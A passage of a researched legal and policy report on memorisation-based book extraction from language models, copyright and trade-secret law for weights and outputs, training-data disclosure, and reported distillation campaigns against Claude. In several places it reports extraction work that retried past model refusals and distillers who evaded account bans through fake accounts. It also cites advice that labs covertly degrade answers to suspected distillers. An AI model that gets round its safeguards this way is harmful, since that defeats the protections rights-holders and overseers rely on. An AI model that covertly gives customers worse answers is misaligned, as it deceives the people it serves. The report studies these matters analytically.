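Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*. Most of the other attempts recovered less than 10% of a book, and the researchers recovered nothing from their control, a novel published in July 2025. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may memorize less or block more of these attempts.

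Liu and colleagues went further by fine-tuning (additionally training) GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books and reported that the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper considers that figure invalid, and the objection is convincing. The measure counted matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the summaries could give the models phrases from the book. In the tests on authors whose books were not used in the fine-tuning, 77% of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues say their controls put chance matches well below their results. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. With GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

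Access to the weights made the work on Llama much more informative than work on closed-weight models. Cooper and colleagues could compute the probability of a passage in one pass, even if the model would recite it only once in a thousand attempts. They could also choose beam search, and no company filtered the output or changed the model from week to week. Customers of a closed-weight model see only its answers. When GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, Ahmed and colleagues could not tell whether the second chapter was absent from the weights or being withheld. They recovered more by starting again from the opening sentence of each chapter and retrying after refusals. Failure to extract a book from a closed-weight model is therefore weak evidence that the book is absent.

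A lab could settle the question without publishing its weights. An independent expert could repeat Cooper and colleagues' experiments inside the lab and take away only the coverage figure for each book. The original experiments, more than 3,000 of them, took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about three hours each, and larger models would need more.

### Whether a model is legally a copy

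If a model counts as a copy of the books it has memorized, a court could order the lab to destroy the model, much as courts order bootleg DVDs destroyed. In November 2025, two European courts ruled within days of each other and disagreed on whether a model counts as a copy.

In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court held that the models behind ChatGPT contained copies of the lyrics and that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers also infringed. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, and the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal,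 which it did in November 2026.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, when GEMA won against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards part of the original and still counts as a copy. The newsletter describes a direct contradiction with the Getty ruling. Different facts may explain some of the contradiction, since ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, whereas the London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs.

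American courts have rejected the argument that a model is automatically a derivative work (an adaptation) of everything it trained on, but none has decided whether a model contains copies of what it memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that judges will apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, formerly represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases and disclosed in the article that he had no clients as of July 2026. Other scholars think a work stored in weights meets the statute's definition of a copy even if no one can extract it.

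Under the functional test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but almost certainly not one of *Sandman Slim*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to judge. It produced more of the Harry Potter book than Gemini did, but only after 258 attempts to get past its refusal, and it is unclear whether extraction that takes so many attempts counts as straightforward under the test. Lemley and Cooper themselves find the test unsatisfying as policy.

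A functional test would also favour secrecy. If a lab can avoid liability by putting a filter in front of its model, the same weights may be lawful on its servers but infringing if it publishes them. Publication also adds risk because each download might count as distributing another copy, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. A lab that wants to publish its weights may therefore have a legal reason not to, and that reason gets stronger the more of other people's work its model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones.

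### Finding out whether a lab used a work

Extraction can also show that a lab trained on a book. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither, but 80 of the 81 books were in well-known pirate collections. The models had probably learned from complete copies rather than from quotations on websites. This method works only for memorized text, so the newspaper cannot use it for the bridge article and would need the lab's own records.

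Without such records, a publisher may not get an answer from a court either. The publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court put four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, recommended that it refuse to answer the two about training, partly because there was a lack of evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He still gave views on training, some of them provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The court does not have to follow his advice.

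The summary the EU requires does not fill this gap. Under its template, a developer has to name only the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, by amount of content, and small companies have to disclose less. Under the AI Act, regulators are to take trade secrets into account, and the summary is supposed to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. Even a summary that named the newspaper's site would not show which articles the lab had kept.

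California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether any of it is copyrighted or licensed. A developer can comply without naming individual books. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its claimed secrets only in general terms.

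xAI's argument has some force. A company that has paid to find and clean an unusual collection of texts would lose part of its advantage if rivals learned where to look. The argument is much weaker for Common Crawl, Wikipedia or a famous pirate library, since every rival already knows about them.

Another California bill, AB 412, proposed in 2025 letting copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that there is no complete register of copyrighted works to check a huge corpus against, and that only the largest companies could afford to try. This is a serious objection to requiring developers to identify every protected work in advance, but it is less serious if the owner supplies the text and the developer only has to search for it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper by a university team, searched trillions of tokens this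 way.

For now, the most thorough check is a lawsuit. American courts can order a lab to let the other side's lawyers and experts inspect its training data, usually on computers the lab controls and under a duty of confidentiality. In 2024, the New York Times's lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data before OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results. A small newspaper probably could not pay for such a search, and the lawyers are not allowed to publish most of what they find.

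### Whether safety justifies hiding the list

Safety is a better reason to keep weights secret than to keep the list of training works secret. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without its safeguards, but a list of the novels and newspaper articles used in training would not help anyone plan an attack.

Publishing a list of training works also raises narrower worries. An attacker who knew which sites a lab relied on could plant text there to influence the next model. A list of works the lab had removed, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, would show people who want to do harm what to read, and someone might reconstruct parts of it by comparing the included works with a journal's full contents. These are reasons to withhold some entries or to delay publication until a model is in use, but they do not apply to the bridge article.

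Even those worries mostly disappear if the lab answers questions one at a time and publishes no list. An author could submit her own book and get a yes or no. If the lab also limited the number of requests and refused those about dangerous research, an attacker would learn almost nothing. The lab's remaining reasons for refusing to offer such a service would be commercial or legal, since rivals might learn about its data and every yes could bring a claim for damages.

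## How the law protects weights and outputs

If a lab finds that a rival has its weights or its model's answers, it can turn to four areas of law: copyright, trade secrets, contract and computer misuse. A newspaper can use the same four against a lab. In the United States, where most of the cases are, the newspaper generally has the better claim under copyright and the lab under the other three.

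### Copyright

A newspaper has a copyright in an article as soon as a reporter writes it, but Anthropic probably has none in Claude's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives two reasons. First, copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register what a machine produces without creative input from a person, and it compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training program sets the billions of numbers in the weights. Second, copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation, and a model's weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

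Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no programmer types it, so a lab could argue that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such original. Their answer seems right, although no court had decided the point at the time.

The lab might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. American law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and in 1991 the Supreme Court refused protection to an ordinary telephone directory. Downloading most of the web and filtering it automatically may not be much more creative than compiling a directory. The lab would also have to argue that the weights contain the works it trained on, which labs deny when authors sue them.

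A model's outputs raise the same authorship problem. Monash Lens cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an American court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. A customer who heavily rewrites Claude's answer may own the rewriting, but Anthropic owns nothing in it. The labs make little claim to own outputs. OpenAI's terms give customers all of its interest in an output, "if any". Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms did the same, provided the customer followed the other terms.

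A rival that trains on Claude's answers probably copies nothing that Anthropic owns, so it wouldn't need a fair use defence. A newspaper owns its articles, but it loses a copyright claim over AI training if a judge finds that the training was fair use.

### Takedown notices

Labs have sent copyright takedown notices anyway. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website that hosts other people's uploads can avoid liability by promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains. No judge reviews the complaint first, so a weak claim can get a file removed, at least until the uploader objects.

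Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and in March 2023 someone leaked them. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies on GitHub. According to Henderson and Lemley, the company stopped sending them once the model had spread widely and people began to contest the notices. No court had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

Three years later, on 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* explains that the leaked software runs around the models, and that the leak did not reveal how the models themselves work. Other accounts show that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project pages) after Anthropic requested a takedown, although heise online reports that figure as the number of requests. Ars Technica reports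 that Anthropic's notice listed one repository and nearly 100 forks, or copies, of it. The notice also alleged that most or all of the other forks infringed, so GitHub took down the whole network, including many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had deliberately published. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), one developer lost a fork that contained no leaked code, and a newsletter writer called the episode DMCA abuse. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then cut the request back to the one repository and 96 forks.

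Anthropic had a better legal basis than Meta, because people can own the copyright in software they write. That basis would be weaker for any parts that Claude wrote without much human direction, for the same reason that nobody owns Claude's other answers.

A newspaper can send the same kind of notice to a website that hosts a pirated copy of the bridge article, but it cannot use one to remove the copy a lab keeps on its own computers for training.

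Another part of the DMCA forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A lab might argue that its safeguards are such a lock because they stop a model from reciting novels it has memorized. The Copyright Office has taken the position that getting around a model's safeguards does not count as bypassing a lock. Henderson and Lemley add that a lab arguing that its safeguards are a lock would be admitting that its model stores copyrighted novels.

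### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects weights much better, because it does not require an author. If a lab takes reasonable steps to keep its weights secret, the law forbids others to acquire them by improper means, such as theft, espionage or breach of a duty of confidence. An outsider or employee who steals the weights file clearly violates the law, so the lab can sue and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

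Under the federal trade secret statute, reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, is expressly not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. This is partly because of patent law, which gives inventors a temporary monopoly if they publish how the invention works. If trade secret law stopped buyers from studying a product, its maker could have a monopoly with no time limit and publish nothing. A lab can likewise patent a training method and reveal it, or keep it secret and accept that others may work it out.

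Ordinary outputs are not secrets, since anyone with an account can get them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers the best counterargument, that a distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts learns far more than any normal customer. Some distillers have also allegedly used prompts designed to draw out hidden instructions. Sokhansanj replies that a legitimate customer could still get the same kind of answers. The case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, but Sokhansanj found no evidence that they had.

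Calculating a model's weights from its outputs is harder to classify. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this for certain layers of a closed-weight model, recovering their exact values. The method looks like ordinary reverse engineering, but the result is part of the secret file. A rival might be free to calculate numbers that it would be illegal to copy. Google's terms forbid customers to try this, so Google would have a contract claim against those who did.

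### Compulife and bulk collection

The case that comes closest to protecting outputs as trade secrets is about life insurance. Compulife keeps rate tables from insurers in an encrypted database, but anyone could get free quotes from its public website. Some competitors hired a person to scrape millions of quotes from the site with a bot, then used the quotes to run their own service.

Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* describes two decisions by the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In 2020 the court reasoned that a person typing in queries by hand would rarely be using improper means, but that using a bot to collect more than any person could might well be improper. In August 2024 it upheld a judgment against Compulife's competitors, reasoning that the whole collection of quotes could be a secret even though each quote was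 public. Four people were jointly liable for more than $552,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Compulife Keeps Trade Secrets Win, Gets Copyright Case Revived* (2024).

A lab could argue that the same reasoning covers millions of answers collected by bots. But the court stressed that scraping can be perfectly legitimate, and that these competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work. Sokhansanj points out that distillation involves no similar copying. The bot also rebuilt part of an existing database, while Claude has no database of finished answers to rebuild.

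A broad reading of *Compulife* could also hurt the labs. Readers can open any article on a newspaper's free website, but collecting the entire archive takes a crawler like the ones labs use. The newspaper would still have to show that it had tried to keep the full archive secret, which would be difficult if it let search engines copy everything. A single published article is not a secret, so trade secret law does little for most authors.

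### Clauses against competing models

Since copyright and trade secret law probably leave outputs unprotected, labs rely on contracts to restrict their use. Henderson and Lemley collected the relevant clauses from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI barred customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic and Google had similar rules, and Microsoft forbade Copilot customers to use its data to improve any other AI service, even indirectly. Meta also banned the use of outputs from Llama 2, an open-weight model, to improve other language models. It dropped the ban for Llama 3.1 and instead required developers who used outputs this way to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

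A contract requires agreement. Most American courts hold visitors to a website's terms if the site links to them conspicuously, and Claude's users must accept Anthropic's terms to open an account. In 2024 a federal judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects web data for sale, because Bright Data could view public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. A newspaper that posts its terms at the bottom of a free page therefore has a weak contract claim against a crawler that never opened an account. If the newspaper requires a login to read its articles, its position is much closer to Anthropic's.

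A contract also binds only the parties to it. Suppose a customer asks Claude a thousand questions and posts the answers online, and another company downloads them for training. That company has no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic might sue the customer, but labs generally let customers share outputs, and Anthropic would struggle to show how much money it had lost. In practice, labs enforce such terms by closing accounts. According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had gone to court to enforce them by late 2024.

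Courts are also wary of promises not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, a software company's licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years, and an appeals court refused to enforce the company's copyright because of it. A lab can usually refuse to sell to a rival, but its legal position is weaker if it sells to the public on condition that buyers do not compete. Henderson and Lemley think these clauses are the least likely of all AI terms to survive in court, though they accept that some judges might enforce them against customers who actually agreed to them.

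### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. The Copyright Act also expressly displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Judges disagree about whether it displaces the right to enforce a contractual promise not to copy.

The best precedent for the labs is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 Seventh Circuit decision. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online for profit. Nobody could own the listings, but the court enforced the licence because a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, while copyright restricts everyone. On this view, a lab can protect answers it does not own by making customers promise not to train on them.

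The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics but accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying the transcriptions. The court held that the Copyright Act overrode Genius's claim because the terms were an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think a lab suing a distiller would be in almost the same position.

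Judge Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's books, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping and selling its users' posts in breach of its terms. In May 2024 Alsup dismissed the case. He asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, a test that judges had seldom used for contracts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, the law professor Guy Rub approves of the test and notes that it avoids several earlier rulings in favour of contracts.

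After X amended its complaint, Alsup restated his reasons that November in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2024). X had only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, so its terms interfered with users' right to decide who could copy them. The terms also took away other people's right to make fair use of the posts, and restricted facts and figures that the Copyright Act leaves free to everyone. He compared X to a historian whose book assembles quotations and facts from other sources. If a second historian copies only those, the first may feel cheated, but copyright law does not protect the effort of collecting them.

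Most of this applies to a lab's ban on training with its outputs. The ban denies rivals the fair use defence that the lab relies on for its own training, and it restricts text that probably belongs to nobody. If anyone owns an answer, it is the customer, whom the ban restricts. But Alsup was objecting to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and he distinguished them from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A large business that negotiated its agreement with Anthropic might still be bound by the ban. Labs can also argue that their clauses only stop customers from building a competitor and leave them free to copy answers for most other purposes.

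No appeals court is likely to review Alsup's reasoning in this case. The parties told him in June 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025).

AI labs would both gain and lose if copyright law overrode website terms. Publishers could not use their terms to forbid training that a court considers fair, so labs could keep collecting public pages. But customers could also train rival models on Claude's answers. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this conflict is one reason labs have not sued. They suggest that, for a similar reason, Google may have tolerated other companies scraping YouTube in violation of its terms. Under their view of the law, Anthropic, Lemley's former client, would lose its main legal protection against distillation.

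A lab could consistently hold that its own terms of service and a newspaper's are both enforceable, or that neither is. But the lab would be hurt more than the newspaper if neither were enforceable. The newspaper could still sue for copyright infringement, while the lab would have few other claims against a distiller that had used its service honestly.

### Computer misuse

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. For years, many courts thought that breaking a website's terms could violate it. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a valid police login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter files that are off limits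 to them, but not when they misuse files they are allowed to see. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes the test as whether the gate to the files is up or down.

A customer who opens a Claude account honestly has permission to access the system, so training a competing model on the answers breaks the contract but probably not the hacking law. Henderson and Lemley would say the same of someone who uses a clever prompt to get around a model's refusal, because that person has not bypassed a password or entered a forbidden part of the system.

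Evading a block is different because the lab has withdrawn permission. If Anthropic closes a company's account for suspected distillation and the company returns under a false name, it knows it is no longer allowed access. Sokhansanj thinks this could bring civil or even criminal liability, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. The argument for liability is plausible but unproven, because a distiller could object that the records in *Cuomo* were private, whereas an invented customer gets only the answers that any real customer would get.

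Alsup made a similar distinction in the X case. He still refused to let X sue over the copying, but he allowed claims that Bright Data had used fake accounts and millions of changing internet addresses to regain access after X blocked it. X never had to prove those allegations at trial, and Bright Data had not yet contested the hacking claim.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit decided that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, even though LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop and had tried to block it. Free news pages are also open to anyone, so a crawler that ignores robots.txt on them is unlikely to violate the law either. A crawler that used false credentials to get behind a paywall might violate it.

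Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit narrowed the law again on 4 August 2026. The court lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant from using Amazon's website, because the customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. A distiller that collected a model's answers through willing customers' accounts might try the same defence. But the court left open whether a developer with more control over its tool could be liable, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms.

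Newspapers may have more use for an older claim, trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's equipment. X alleged that scrapers forced it to buy 10–20% more server capacity, at a cost of more than $100 million a year, and Judge Alsup let the claim proceed. A newspaper could make the same claim against an AI crawler if it could show that the crawler had overloaded its website and damaged its service. Anthropic would find this claim harder to make against a distiller that had paid for every token.

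## Distillation and web scraping compared

A lab that trains on a newspaper's articles and a rival that trains on the output of the lab's model use nearly the same technique. The dispute is mostly about how each got the text, whether the source had told them not to use it, and what they sold afterwards.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer prompts a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, called the student, on its answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in 2024. They picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

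The word "distillation" originally referred only to training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "bridge" 0.6, "road" 0.3 and "tunnel" 0.1, the student learns all three numbers, which teach it more than the single word "bridge" would. Customers of a closed-weight model normally see only the chosen word. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore describes modern distillation as training on synthetic data.

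Distillers can learn more from each answer if they also get the reasoning that a model writes before answering. OpenAI hides that reasoning by default, and Google began hiding Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. Some distillers try to reconstruct the reasoning by giving the model a finished answer and asking it to write out, step by step, how someone might have reached it.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student is therefore trained on its own text, and only the scores come from the teacher.

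### The reported campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed to MiniMax more than 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding and using software tools, and to Moonshot more than 3.4 million. It attributed just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three, and said some of these used Claude as a grader.

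Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot partly by matching request details to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

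Other labs made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had disguised how they reached the models to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported attempts to clone Gemini with up to 100,000 queries but did not say who was responsible. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, called Google's complaint hypocritical because Google had trained Gemini on other people's web pages without paying them.

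In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send that many, so a lab has to look for patterns across accounts.

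Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic published totals and a sample prompt but no logs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged after the spring's events that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies targeted for distillation.

### What 16 million exchanges might cost

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which is reasonable for coding, where the model often reads long files. The table also assumes the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest public model that February, which was $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million returned.

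| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost if one-fifth are returned by Claude | Cost if all are returned by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $1.4 million | $4 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $3.6 million | $10 million |

The true cost was probably lower, because resellers and shared subscriptions can be much cheaper than the list price. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's part would have cost between about $14,000 and $94,000. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the billions American labs spend on the computing that produces such models. But these figures exclude the distiller's own work of writing prompts, filtering answers and training the student model.

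The quantities also differ between companies. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an open model, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. MiniMax's share is therefore large enough to matter. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share, at most about 4 billion tokens, to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

### The American response and the Chinese replies

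On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent government departments a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with the labs, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. He also conceded, according to Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

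The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai saw the memorandum as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests.

Congress was already considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Next Web reports that members introduced it on 15 April and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that extract American models' capabilities and the networks that supply them with fake accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and consider restricting exports to them, and the President could choose to freeze their property. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and Just Security said Congress might add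 it to the annual defence bill. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover distillation, and in mid-November Reuters still described the practice as "not illegal".

In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to a US official cited in AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was willing to act where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Later that month, Ruwitch (2026), in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, reported the White House's charge that Chinese firms were using distillation to gain an edge. Much of the argument that followed was about Moonshot's model Kimi K3.

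In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation about K3 official. In a joint advisory, they allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. They name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They think the Chinese government probably knew, and they describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

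The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. Both came out months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1.

The agencies advise labs to detect suspicious accounts, share information, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. If a lab altered its answers to a customer it wrongly suspected, that customer would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

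Chinese organisations have been fairly open about some of their distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, and found that Alibaba researchers had described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Government documents encouraged distillation to bring cheap AI to factories, but did not tell companies to distil American models in particular.

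### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert thinks the usefulness of distillation depends on the stage of training. Near the end of training, developers show a model example answers to imitate, then let it practise on problems and reward its successes, which is called reinforcement learning. Distilled answers help most with the imitation, especially when a model is entering a subject it handles badly, such as research-level physics. During reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own attempts, which take most of the computing and cannot be replaced by another model's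 answers. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

Lambert also doubts the claim about K3, because Fable 5, released in June, probably came out too late to affect it. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Researchers who publish their training data have found it hard to replace older, smaller teachers with the newest models. Beren (2026) similarly accepts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that synthetic data is a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that distillation drives most of the Chinese labs' progress.

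The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence that the companies valued the data, but it does not show how much the data improved their models. The agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it supports chip export controls and argues that Chinese progress built on distillation does not prove that the controls have failed, while Lambert builds the kind of open models that often depend on distilled data.

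Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek made by far the fewest of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet is among China's most powerful developers. This suggests that distillation may contribute little to DeepSeek's strength, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic could count only the traffic it caught on its own service, and OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models. Sokhansanj wants the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure how much distillation improves dangerous abilities. Developers could run a simpler test by training the same student model with and without the distilled answers and comparing the results.

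Even some supporters of a crackdown expect modest effects. War on the Rocks argues that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Interconnected, an investor's newsletter, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have their own data. Distillation probably helps a lab catch up faster in particular skills, and MiniMax's campaign was large enough for that. The public evidence does not establish that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

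### The two practices step by step

The table compares a lab that crawls a newspaper's website with a company that distils Claude in the way Anthropic described.

| Step | Crawling a newspaper | Distilling Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open pages, usually free | An account, usually paid for |
| Stated refusal | robots.txt and the site's terms | Terms of use and a ban on access from China |
| Evasion | Often none, though publishers accuse some crawlers of it | Fake accounts and resellers |
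| Copying | Whole articles, which the newspaper owns | Answers, which probably nobody owns |
| Training | The model learns to predict the articles | The model learns to predict the answers, or learns from scores |
| Effect on the source | Readers may stop visiting | Customers may switch to the rival |

Distillation and web scraping are most alike in the training step. They differ most in evasion and copying, because distillers deceive the lab whereas crawlers copy work that someone owns.

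#### Refusal

Website owners refuse crawlers mainly through robots.txt, a voluntary convention dating from 1994. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt amounts to breaking a technical lock. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

The terms of the repair-guide website iFixit forbade training AI on its pages. In July 2024 its chief executive, Kyle Wiens, complained that Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, had nevertheless requested those pages about a million times in a day. The requests stopped after iFixit changed its robots.txt file, which the crawler followed even though it had not followed the terms.

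Labs generally treat a publisher's silence as permission to train on its work, so a publisher that objects has to tell each lab's crawler to stop. Labs do the opposite with their own outputs. Anthropic, for example, forbids anyone to train a competing model on Claude's answers without its permission. If newspapers applied the same rule to crawlers, a lab would have to ask before training on their articles.

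Publishers are trying to strengthen their refusals of scraping. Writing on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026, Noble criticised efforts to build these restrictions into the internet's technical standards. She acknowledges that AI crawlers can slow websites or knock them offline, and that some sites cannot afford to upgrade, but warns that locking out automated visitors would also lock out archives, security researchers and journalists. Closed labs can likewise point out that some restrictions on them would hurt academics, who often use the labs' models to create research data.

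#### Reddit v. Anthropic

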